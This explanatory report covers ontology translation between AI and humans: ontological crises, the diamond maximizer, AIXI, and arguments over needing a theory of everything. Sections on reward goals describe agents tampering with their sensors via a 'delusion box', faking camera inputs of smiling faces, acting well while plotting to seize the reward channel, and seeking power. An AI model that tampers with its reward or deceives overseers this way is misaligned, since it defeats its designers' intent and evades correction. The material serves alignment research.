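# Ontology translation between humans and alien or more capable agents, and whether it needs a theory of everything

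## What an ontology is and why it may need translating

An agent's ontology is the set of states, objects, properties and laws in its model of the world. A chess program's ontology contains pieces, squares and legal moves, and a chemist's contains atoms and bonds. The word comes from philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists, but computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality (Pärnpuu, 2016, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*). An ontology in this sense can be too coarse or wrong, and two systems can have different ontologies of the same world.

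Such differences matter once one agent works for another. People state their goals in human terms, such as a clean floor, a healthy patient or a solvent company. An AI that models the world in other terms needs a way to tell which states in its model count as a clean floor, and its owners need a way to learn what the model predicts. Ontology translation means mapping the states or concepts of one ontology onto those of another while preserving what matters.

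### The parts of an ontology

A formal definition starts from the actions an agent can take and the observations it can receive. Given those, an ontology has four parts:

- a set of possible world states
- a probability distribution over the state in which the world starts
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in a given state.

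Engineers call this structure a partially observable Markov decision process, because the agent receives observations but never the state itself. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the same structure and writes the two functions as s(t+1) ~ p(· | s(t), a(t)) and o(t) ~ p(· | s(t)), where s is the state, a the action and o the observation.

A world model is the internal model an agent uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. Zhu says researchers now use the term loosely, applying it to video generators, learned simulators and much else. A world model is built from an ontology, which is the set of kinds of thing the model represents. The four-part definition blurs this distinction slightly, because it counts the starting probabilities as part of the ontology.

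An ontology small enough to write out in full is that of a robot vacuum cleaner on a row of ten squares, a variant of a standard textbook example. A state consists of the robot's position and whether each square is clean, which makes 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 states. The robot starts on a random square, and each square is clean with probability one half. It has three actions: left, right and suck. Moving left from the leftmost square, or right from the rightmost, leaves it where it is. Sucking makes the current square clean with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing. The robot's two possible observations, "clean" and "dirty", concern only the square it is on. It never observes its position, but after moving left nine times it can be sure it is on the leftmost square.

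The goal is a separate item. A utility function assigns a number to each possible state or history, where a higher number means more desirable. For the robot, it might count the clean squares at each step, shrink the count by a factor of 0.99 for every step of delay, and add everything up:

U = Σ 0.99^t × (number of clean squares at time t)

The maximum score is 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000, for a floor that is clean from the start and stays clean forever. U takes states as its input, so a robot that parked on one clean square would score lower for every dirty square among the other nine, even though it would only ever observe "clean".

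### When the ontology changes

Now suppose the robot adopts a better model, in which each square holds some number of grains of dust and the sensor reads "dirty" at twenty grains or more. The old utility function takes as input which squares are clean, but the new states contain only numbers of grains. "Clean" could mean no grains or fewer than twenty. The robot never had to distinguish these before, so the old goal doesn't determine which meaning to use, and the choice affects how the robot ranks some floors.

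De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, coined the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent's goal is no longer well defined because its ontology has changed. His example is an agent taught classical physics, whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum ontology, that ontology may not refer to atoms, which would leave the goal undefined. Pärnpuu compares this to a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, and who then loses her faith. She may still want to help the poor, but she has to fit that goal into her new view of the world.

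This form of the problem is recent. De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and he traces the ideas to discussions with Roko Mijic in 2009. Pärnpuu credits him with the first definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky later asked more broadly how an agent can keep pursuing the same facts about the outside world while it changes its representation of that world. This is the problem of ontology identification, which means taking a model whose form nobody knew in advance and finding the things in it that a goal refers to. Its best-known test case is an imaginary machine built to make as much diamond as possible.

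### Why the same data can give different ontologies

Logic alone does not guarantee that two competent modellers with the same evidence will share an ontology. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, recall the philosopher W. V. Quine's famous point that models can agree on every testable prediction yet have completely different internal structures. They consider two agents who assign the same probability to every observation but explain the observations with different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly.

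Translating between models of the robot's world can be easy or hard. One model may have the robot moving along a fixed floor, while another has the floor sliding beneath a stationary robot. No observation could tell the two apart, but each state of one matches exactly one state of the other, so translation only requires relabelling. The dust model is harder to translate because many arrangements of grains correspond to the same pattern of clean and dirty squares. It would be harder still to translate an enormous table that gives, for every history of actions and observations, the chance that the next observation is "clean". The table predicts as well as the other models but contains no floor, so only someone who already had the idea of a floor could recover the squares from it.

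A small experiment shows the same thing happening in trained systems. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict a planet's positions on simulated elliptical orbits. Networks given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, much as Kepler would have done. When the researchers restricted the networks to the most recent positions on the same kind of orbit, they found that the networks represented gravitational forces internally instead.

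Good predictions are therefore weak evidence about what a model contains. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that accurately predicted planetary trajectories, even for solar systems it had not seen. But the force law recovered from how the network extrapolated from a little information about forces was nonsense. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this failure to the input format, which split each coordinate into 7,000 bins without indicating that neighbouring bins were close together. These results come from small networks and one textbook mechanics problem. They show that similar data can produce different ontologies, but not how often this happens in large systems.

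The question also arises for an AI that has no component labelled "world model". *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for recovering that model from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise, although the reconstruction is poorer for agents that randomise. The original algorithm recovers a transition function, which describes which states follow which. A translator would have to deal with the variables the agent computes with, and the algorithm does not reveal them.

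### What "richer" can mean

Discussions of advanced AI often assume that its ontology will be richer than the human one. "Richer" can refer to several differences, and an ontology can have some of them without the others.

A richer ontology may have finer states than a poorer one. Pärnpuu calls this a difference of granularity and gives the example of subatomic theory replacing atomic theory. A richer ontology may also contain variables that the poorer one lacks. Astronomers added Neptune to their model of the solar system to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had knowingly seen it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use this case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to show how a hidden variable can become observable, as Neptune did when Johann Galle identified it through a telescope in September 1846.

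Or the AI may just predict better. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams data from its camera and its LiDAR, a laser device for measuring distance, to a human operator. Both receive the same data, but the operator can't interpret the LiDAR's cloud of points, while the drone uses it to work out the shape and distance of every object nearby. The operator already knows what shapes and distances are, so needs only good estimates of them, not a new concept. This is a much easier problem than de Blanc's, where the concept itself is missing.

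A model with finer states does not necessarily predict better. The robot's dust model can make exactly the same sensor predictions as the old one, and its extra detail matters only to someone who cares about the grains.

### Two directions of translation

There are two ways to avoid translating, and both have drawbacks. The AI could plan inside the human ontology, using its greater speed to search through more plans, but it would have to give up its better predictions. If a plan depended on a technology that the human model didn't account for, that model would predict that the plan did nothing. Alternatively, the programmers could write the utility function directly in the AI's ontology. De Blanc points out that they must be able to understand the ontology to do this. They usually can if they designed it, but may not be able to if the agent learned it from experience.

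Without these escapes, translation has to put the human goal into the terms of the AI's model, so that the AI can act on it. This requires a rule that matches the states of the AI's model to the states over which people defined the goal. De Blanc's method, for example, looks for such a rule by comparing how the two models behave. Translation also has to put the AI's knowledge into human terms, so that people can judge what it is doing and proposes to do.

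Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat both as problems of communication. They assume that humans and machines each have some concepts the other lacks, and propose coining new words for both kinds. In a demonstration, they trained a language model to attach a new word to a human notion of response length, which let them control how long its answers were. They made another word for the model's own notion of a good response, and used it to study what the model rates highly. Teaching a machine a human concept is a separate task from teaching people a machine's concept.

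People can sometimes learn new concepts from a more capable agent. Hewitt and colleagues report that researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, and taught them to four grandmasters. All four had won world championship titles, so the result is weak evidence about what an ordinary player could learn. The grandmasters and AlphaZero also already shared the pieces and rules of chess.

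Success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other. To carry the robot's goal into a new model, a translator only needs to get the number of clean squares right. A translator that did only this would serve the goal perfectly but couldn't tell the owner whether the robot had scratched the floor, which an owner who forgot to mention scratches in the goal especially needs to know. In the other direction, an AI might answer every question accurately and still pursue something its owner never wanted.

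Translating a goal also leaves less room for error than translating a report. A report only has to be right about the situations people ask about, but a goal under heavy optimisation has to be right about nearly every situation the AI could bring about, because a search for high scores will tend to find a bad state that the translation wrongly scores as good. Reports, however, are hard to check. Friedl and colleagues note that developers cannot directly reward correct answers about things they cannot observe, and those are the things they would most like to ask about. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

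### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Many arguments about ontologies use two idealised constructions, which show what prediction and action would look like if computing power were unlimited.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is a method for predicting a sequence of symbols without knowing what produces it. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with about a thousand times the weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) defines the prior probability M(x) of a sequence x as the sum of these weights over all the (minimal) programs whose output begins with x. The probability that a symbol y comes next is then M(xy) / M(x). If a computable process generates the data, these predictions converge rapidly on the true probabilities,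 but M is incomputable, so real systems can only approximate it. A program's contribution to M(x) depends only on its length and output, not on the ontology it uses internally. It may simulate atoms or fields, or keep records that no human could read.

Around 2000, Marcus Hutter built on this foundation to define an ideal agent, AIXI. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers all the programs that would have turned its past actions into its past observations and rewards, weights them by length as before, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can expect more reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.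 AIXI is incomputable too, and because it considers only computable worlds, it cannot model itself as part of its world. Genewein and colleagues mention recent work that extends the theory to agents inside their environments.

AIXI never has an ontological crisis because its goal is the reward signal, and the form of that signal stays the same whichever programs predict best. De Blanc found this solution unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate.

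## Goals about the physical world rather than about observations

Some goals are defined over an agent's inputs, such as maximizing AIXI's reward signal or keeping smiling faces on a camera feed. These goals need no translation, because the inputs keep their format whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. But they give the agent a reason to manipulate those inputs, which is the problem that worried de Blanc.

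*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes an agent that watches a video stream and receives reward only while the stream shows smiling human faces. Soares argues that a capable enough agent will put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. He doesn't think having people hand out the reward would help. They could penalise any tampering they noticed, but a capable agent would behave well while it looked for a way to take over the reward channel permanently. Better sensors only make fooling them harder, and the agent does what its designers intended only if doing so is the easiest way to get the reward.

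Designers are also poor at foreseeing the easy ways to meet an objective without doing what they intended. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit whose tracks worked as a radio, amplifying oscillations from nearby computers.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this worry formally by placing a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program, d. The box applies d to the true observation, o′, so the agent receives o = d(o′). At first d changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any program. The box represents every way a real agent might tamper with its own sensors.

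Take a reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to maximise a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), if we generously assume that the agent would earn the full reward in any world without a box. The first amount is larger when

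P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent switches to the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. The threshold is below 1 whenever honest work earns less than the maximum. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become sure enough to switch. They give an argument for this but not a full proof.

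Changing the goal does not help much if the new goal is still about observations. An agent whose goal is to observe a particular outcome will feed itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that scores points for correct predictions will feed itself observations that are easy to predict. Both stop observing the real world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still see everything else.

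Ring and Orseau found one exception, an agent whose goal is to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It has no lasting use for the delusion box because it learns little from observations it has programmed itself. So a goal about observations doesn't always lead to self-delusion, but few people want an AI only for its curiosity.

They also considered agents whose code the environment can rewrite. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The reinforcement-learning agent's reward is already at the maximum, so all it can lose is the ability to keep the box running.

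### Computing utility from a learned model

The alternative is to define the goal over the environment as the agent models it. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) starts with the example of his own dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model of the dogs, and uses what he sees and hears only as evidence for the model. Watching a film does not change his judgement about the dogs, because he knows the film is make-believe.

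Hibbard's agent works in two steps. First, it finds the most probable program q that explains its history h of actions and observations, giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. This program has internal states that the agent does not observe. Second, the agent scores each possible history z of those internal states and averages the scores by probability:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

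where the sum runs over all z.

In one of his two examples, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent can observe the variable, or it can use a delusion box to observe whatever it likes instead. It scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's present value. If it keeps observing the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it leaves the delusion box on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. The agent gains nothing by faking the observation, because its score depends on the variable in the model.

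This is a good but limited answer to the delusion box. Hibbard gives examples rather than a proof that covers a broad class of agents. The agent's incentive to keep observing also depends on randomness in the environment, since in a deterministic one an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need observations. Finally, the approach requires the model to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

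It is harder to decide which variables the goal should depend on, because the designers write the goal before the model exists. In chess, they know the whole environment in advance and can program the model themselves. If they know nothing about the environment, Hibbard says, they cannot define a model-based goal. The physical world is between these two cases. The designers know that it contains people, companies and crops, so they can write descriptions of these for the agent to match against its model once it has learned one. A description might consist of text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for the matching exist but does not supply any.

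Hibbard's other example depends heavily on this assumption. The environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent observes two of them. The goal refers to "the environment variable that is not observed". The two visible variables usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two such variables have only four combinations, so the agent has to add a third to its model, and this third variable matches the description. But this works because Hibbard stipulates that the agent builds its models from true-or-false variables. A model with a single variable that takes eight values would predict just as well, but nothing in it would match the description. Hibbard accepts that a description may match nothing or several things. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears.

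### AIXI with other goals

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's total reward with any continuous utility function over histories of actions and observations. They do so partly out of concern that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. The change allows a much wider choice of goals, but a goal about the physical world must still be expressed in terms of actions and observations.

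A utility function is continuous, roughly, if events in the far future can make only a small difference to the score. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t scores 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button at some point, but whichever step it chooses, waiting one more step would score higher. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous.

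Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide what it means when one of AIXI's hypotheses stops making predictions. It could mean that the agent has died, or only that the hypothesis doesn't cover what happens next. In one of their examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction first. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end means death and no further reward, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the end as ignorance and assuming the worst reward that could follow, which in this example is 1 per step. By their formula, always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it over action 1.

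Their utility functions take histories as input, not states of the environment. Such functions can still express goals about the physical world, because Hibbard's u(h) is also a function of the history. A designer could choose a function that returns the expected amount of diamond given everything the agent has done and seen. But writing that function requires a way to find diamond in the agent's hypotheses.

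### The diamond maximizer

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment about this difficulty. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* poses the task of writing a program that would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The program may use unlimited computing power, runs on a processor separate from the rest of the world, and meets no other agents like itself. These assumptions set aside many other problems. The choice of goal does too, because human values are complicated, while the amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

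The definition leaves two obstacles. The first is that we may not know what the universe is fundamentally made of. We can define a carbon atom as an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and a proton in terms of quarks, but quarks may be made of something we have not discovered. Arbital calls this the unknown substrate.

The other obstacle is that we might not be able to find diamond in the agent's model, even if we knew exactly what diamond was. If AIXI has a webcam, we know what the webcam bits predicted by one of its programs mean, but not what the rest of the program represents. The best predictor might even simulate another universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show. To count diamonds in that program, we would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts about our world. Asking for pictures of diamonds instead would bring back the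 original problem, because the agent could put pictures in front of its webcam.

The technical tutorial *ontology identification* describes a programmer who tries to avoid this problem by experiment. She shows the AI graphite and diamond, and notes which parts of its model respond. Then the AI reorganises its model to save computation, and she no longer knows which parts represent carbon. According to Arbital, this kind of trouble will probably come well before any from new physics, since an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks.

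### What happens when carbon turns out to have parts

Arbital isolates the problem of the unknown substrate by assuming that the representation is known. In its example, programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms, written in one fixed format. The format represents each carbon atom as a type-6 object, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. The programmers also supply a bridge rule, which converts the simulated light that falls on the simulated webcam into predicted webcam data.

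AIXI-atomic then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. No universe it can represent has nuclei, so it cannot explain the results as we would. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that the world contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent therefore tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Nobody knows what this would lead it to do in our universe, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

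Simply allowing the agent to believe in nuclei would not fix this. Suppose it gives probability 0.999999 to a universe made of quarks, and one in a million to the giant atomic computer. The old utility function finds no type-6 objects in the quark universe, so it returns zero there whatever the agent does. If D(a) is the amount of diamond that action a produces outside the atomic computer, the expected utility of a is

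0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × D(a)

The agent ranks its actions by D(a) alone. It is almost certain that it lives in a world made of quarks, but this belief doesn't affect what it does.

The sensible response is to redefine the goal, so that "carbon atom" now means a nucleus with six protons together with its electrons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and offers no general formula for it. Even here, the new definition covers cases that the old goal left open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than the most common form of carbon but makes the same chemical bonds. It counts as carbon under the new definition, but the old goal does not determine whether it should.

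Today's programmers could write quantum fields into the format, but the same failure would recur if quantum fields turned out to have a deeper explanation. Soares asks what set of possible environments is certain to contain reality, given that reality once looked Newtonian to scientists. He also points out that a real agent is part of its universe, a difficulty the thought experiment avoids by keeping the processor separate. Suppose a predictor considers only programs that take at most t steps per turn. Running all of them takes the predictor more than t steps, so simulating any universe that contains it also takes more than t steps. The predictor therefore excludes every such universe and gives its own existence a probability of zero. Some later proposals, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism, try to specify a form of hypothesis that would suit any universe.

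Designers may not need the complete fundamental physics before they can state a goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that everything people value exists only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs. Our values survive changes in fundamental physics because we never defined them at that level. An agent's goals could perhaps survive such changes too if it kept models at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. But Arbital reports no theory of how to reason with probabilities across such levels, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open what should happen if the high level itself changes.

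An unsigned commenter on the Arbital page argues that the diamond example creates its own difficulty, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into a fixed model of the world. The commenter considers this a dead end even for diamonds, and thinks an agent should instead learn from its perceptions what words refer to, so that it could learn this again under new physics. The article discusses identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. The agent would then have to find causes within its hypotheses, which may not be possible if those hypotheses are arbitrary programs. A picture of a diamond also has many causes, including the camera and the photographer, so the agent would need to choose among them. It could ask its programmers, but if they had defined "programmer" in terms of carbon atoms, it would have to solve the same problem to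 find them.

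## The argument that a theory of everything is needed

AIXI-atomic failed because its designers had fixed a set of possible worlds that left out the real one. This might suggest that nobody can safely give an AI a goal about the physical world until physics is complete. The argument for that conclusion has five premises:

1. The goal is a function of the true physical state of the world.
2. A function needs a domain, so the designers must specify the set of physical states that it can take as input.
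3. The domain must contain the actual world. Otherwise the function gives no sensible value to anything that really happens.
4. The designers must be able to pick out the things they value, such as people or diamonds, within those states.
5. The agent must know where in the world it is, or it can't tell what its actions will do to those things.

If all five hold, the designers seem to need a theory of everything before they can state the goal.

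No one seems to have published the whole argument. The closest version is a view Demski calls "reductive utility", which he describes in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* in order to reject it. On this view, each possible world is a configuration of some basic stuff, like quarks or strings, and a utility function assigns a number to each configuration. If people care about beauty or consciousness, the utility function must include a way to detect them in these configurations. The view also allows for facts about where the agent is in the universe. Demski doesn't recall anyone defending it except in conversation, but he expects that many people assume a good part of it.

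Premise 3 comes from the discussion of AIXI-atomic and from Soares's question about which set of environments is certain to contain reality. *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* directly states a conclusion of this kind. It lists finding "the true ontology" as a requirement for advanced AI to turn out well, along with finding the true morality and winning the race to build advanced AI.

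### Three meanings of the phrase

A theory of everything normally means a complete description of the fundamental laws and contents of the universe, which this report calls final physics. Nobody has it yet. The standard model of particle physics covers the known phenomena other than gravity, using about 20 constants that physicists have to measure. General relativity covers gravity, but no accepted theory combines the two.

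"Theory of everything" could also mean a universal framework, a format for hypotheses general enough to describe any physics that might turn out to be true. The set of all computer programs is such a framework if the universe is computable. It contains the correct theory but doesn't identify which program that is.

A "theory of everything" could also mean a bridging account, which links physics to human concepts by specifying which physical states contain a person, a pain or a diamond. *How to get that Friendly Singularity* criticizes plans for safe AI for leaving out "the ontological problem", of which consciousness is the main part. It proposes starting from experience and asking what sort of thing could have it, instead of fitting experience into the ontology of mathematical physics. If that is right, even a complete physics might omit some of what people value.

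Premise 1 is a claim about what goals are and needs no theory. A universal framework would satisfy premises 2 and 3, because its domain would contain the actual world whatever the physics turned out to be. Premise 4 needs a bridging account, since a physicist with the final equations would still have to work out which solutions contain happy people. Premise 5 needs the observer's location, which is additional information. Designers need final physics only if they choose one ontology in advance and write the goal directly in it, as in AIXI-atomic.

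### Tegmark's case for goals about particles

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) argues for something close to premise 1. He points out that the tasks people give to machines and to each other are usually limited to a known time and setting, such as winning a game of chess or driving legally to an address. The final goal of a superintelligent AI might cover the entire future of the universe. Quantum effects aside, he says, a truly well-defined goal of that kind would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time.

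He sees several obstacles to writing such a goal. Time may have no end, and particles that reached the desired arrangement early would typically not stay in it. There are more than a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) possible arrangements to evaluate. The vast majority of them contain no stars, planets or people, and humans have no experience to help them judge how good such universes are.

A utility function can cover a huge number of arrangements without anyone evaluating them one at a time. The vacuum robot's utility function covers 10,240 states in a single line, and a rule that counted carbon atoms would cover any number of arrangements. The strangeness of the arrangements is a more serious problem than their number, because a short rule will assign a value to every strange universe, whether or not people would agree with that value on reflection.

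Tegmark also argues that a better world model can undermine an AI's goal. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then it gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to a goal like making human life as meaningful as possible. He traces words such as "beautiful" and "good" to preferences that evolution gave us, and sees no guarantee that a superintelligent AI could define them rigorously.

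Souls are a harder case than carbon atoms because nothing in the AI's new model does what the programmers thought souls did, whereas carbon atoms had an obvious successor in the new physics. If the programmers had known the final physics, they would have known not to write a goal about souls, but they still wouldn't have known what to ask for instead.

Tegmark concludes that the only programmable goals guaranteed to stay well defined are those stated purely in physical terms, such as maximising entropy or the computing capacity of the universe. He sees no reason to think any of these would be desirable. Humans are probably not the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with such a goal could achieve it better by eliminating us.

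But AIXI-atomic's goal was also purely physical, and it failed because the physics was wrong. A goal about particle arrangements is permanent only if the final physics includes particles. Premise 3 therefore applies to Tegmark's definable goals as much as to any others.

### Why a complete theory can predict nothing

Hutter (2010) treats premise 5 mathematically in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, showing that a theory can describe the universe perfectly and still predict nothing if it doesn't specify where the observer is.

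His most extreme example is the string that results from writing the binary numbers one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

A program of a few lines can generate a string that contains every finite pattern of bits. If a finite pattern of bits can encode the history of our universe, then the string contains that history. But it also contains every other history, including those that match ours until today and differ tomorrow. To predict anything, we would need to know our place in the string, and specifying that place takes about as many bits as writing out the history.

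Hutter therefore judges a theory together with its observer localisation, the extra information needed to say where in the described universe a given observer is. Let q be a program that generates a universe, and s a program that extracts one observer's observations from it. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's past observations exactly, Hutter selects the pair with the smallest value of

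Length(q) + Length(s)

Running that pair further gives the predictions.

Suppose an observer has a record of one million bits, and four theories can all reproduce it. The bit counts below are invented.

| Theory | Length of theory | Length of localisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics with the observer at the centre | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Ordinary physics | 10,000 | 200 | 10,200 |
| Run every program | 300 | 10,200 | 10,500 |
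| List every string | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |

Listing every string is the shortest theory, but it has the longest total once the localisation is added, because its localisation is as long as the record itself. Physics with the observer at the centre needs no localisation but has more complicated laws, much as ancient astronomers needed epicycles to keep the Earth at the centre. Ordinary physics has the shortest total because its laws are 2,000 bits shorter than the observer-centred ones and its localisation adds only 200 bits.

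"Run every program" generates all computable universes, including ours if ours is computable. Locating the observer takes 10,000 bits to specify the program that generates our universe and another 200 to specify the observer's place in it. The total is 300 bits more than for ordinary physics, and the predictions are the same. Hutter shows that physicists can restate any theory they find as a location within "run every program", using a small fixed number of extra bits. Without such a location, "run every program" makes no predictions. So a universal framework makes premise 3 easy to satisfy, but someone still has to discover the physics.

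Localisation takes far fewer bits within a single universe. Hutter estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 bits to pick out one person from seven billion. He guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, so the 111 bits for location add less than 0.1 per cent. These figures measure the length of the answer, not the work of finding it, and no algorithm can find the shortest pair in general. Still, premise 5 requires little unless the theory contains a huge number of places where the observer might be.

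Locating the agent doesn't support premise 4, because the program s is a bridge rule for the observer's sensors and doesn't identify diamonds or people.

If an agent's goal concerns the total amount of diamond, the agent's location matters only for predicting what its actions will do. Other goals refer to a particular location. Taylor's *A case for AI alignment being difficult* gives the example of Alice, who wants good food in her own stomach. An AI that serves Alice has to find her in its model and get the food to her rather than to itself.

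### Starting from the observer

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, avoids the localisation problem by starting with the observer instead of the world. His basic object is the observer state, a finite string of bits that contains all the observer's memories and present observations, conscious or not. His single postulate is that universal induction, the idea behind Solomonoff's predictor, determines the chance that an observer in state x will next be in state y. Roughly, y is more likely if it has a shorter description given x. These chances are not beliefs, since an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall next even if it is incapable of belief.

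Müller's theory doesn't assume an external world, but he proves that in the long run it will appear to observers as if there were one, with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. If the universe contained a thousand exact copies of an observer, she would not have to work out which copy she was before predicting what she would see next, because the probabilities depend only on the state all the copies share. Müller says the theory is not a theory of everything and would not help find a theory of quantum gravity.

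Under this approach, an agent with a goal about the world no longer has to find itself in a physical description, but the theory's basic level contains only observer states. A goal defined over those states would be about observations and memories, and such goals give the agent an incentive to delude itself. The designers could instead define the goal over the external world that emerges, but then they would have to find the diamonds in it, as before. Müller also describes extreme situations in which the emergent objective reality breaks down, and a goal defined over it would presumably break down too.

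### Goals with a limited scope

Tegmark's contrast between a game of chess and the future of the universe suggests a way to reject premise 1. An AI that has to fix a sink by this afternoon needs to tell working sinks from leaking ones. Discoveries about quarks are unlikely to change which sinks leak, so the goal need not be a function of the complete physical state.

Taylor considers two designs of this sort. A low-impact AI tries to do its task without unintended side effects, and a myopic AI pursues only short-term goals. Both have drawbacks. A low-impact AI running a paperclip factory might leave useful resources in the ground and lose out to less careful competitors. People using myopic AIs would have to break long projects, such as space exploration, into short tasks.

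Avoiding side effects is also a goal about everything outside the task. The AI has to tell which changes to the rest of the world matter, so the constraint must include much of what was in the unlimited goal. Taylor thinks low impact would be hard to specify.

A review of Taylor's post describes another limited goal. According to the reviewer, optimists such as Paul Christiano typically want an AI to follow instructions as the person giving them intended, so that people can correct its mistakes, and don't plan to give it human values. This makes a change of ontology less dangerous, because a bad reinterpretation need not be permanent. But the AI would still have to interpret each instruction and correction in terms of its new model.

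### Values without complete worlds

Demski rejects premise 2. He prefers a version of decision theory associated with Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns utilities to events, such as "the floor is clean tonight". These events need not be built from complete worlds. A world would be an event specific enough to settle every question, but the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that any event can be divided further.

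The utilities must be consistent when an event divides. If A may or may not hold within event E, then

U(E) = [P(E and A) × U(E and A) + P(E and not A) × U(E and not A)] / P(E)

Suppose the owner of the vacuum robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the floor will be clean and unscratched, which she values at 10, and a 0.2 chance that it will be clean but scratched, which she values at 2. The value of a clean floor is then (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.8 = 8. She can calculate this without knowing what floors are ultimately made of. If she later learns about grains of dust, she can divide "clean" into finer cases.

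Philosophers have long had this option. Schwarz notes that decision theorists can identify outcomes with complete worlds or, following David Lewis, with "value-level propositions". Roughly, these specify how good things are and leave everything else open.

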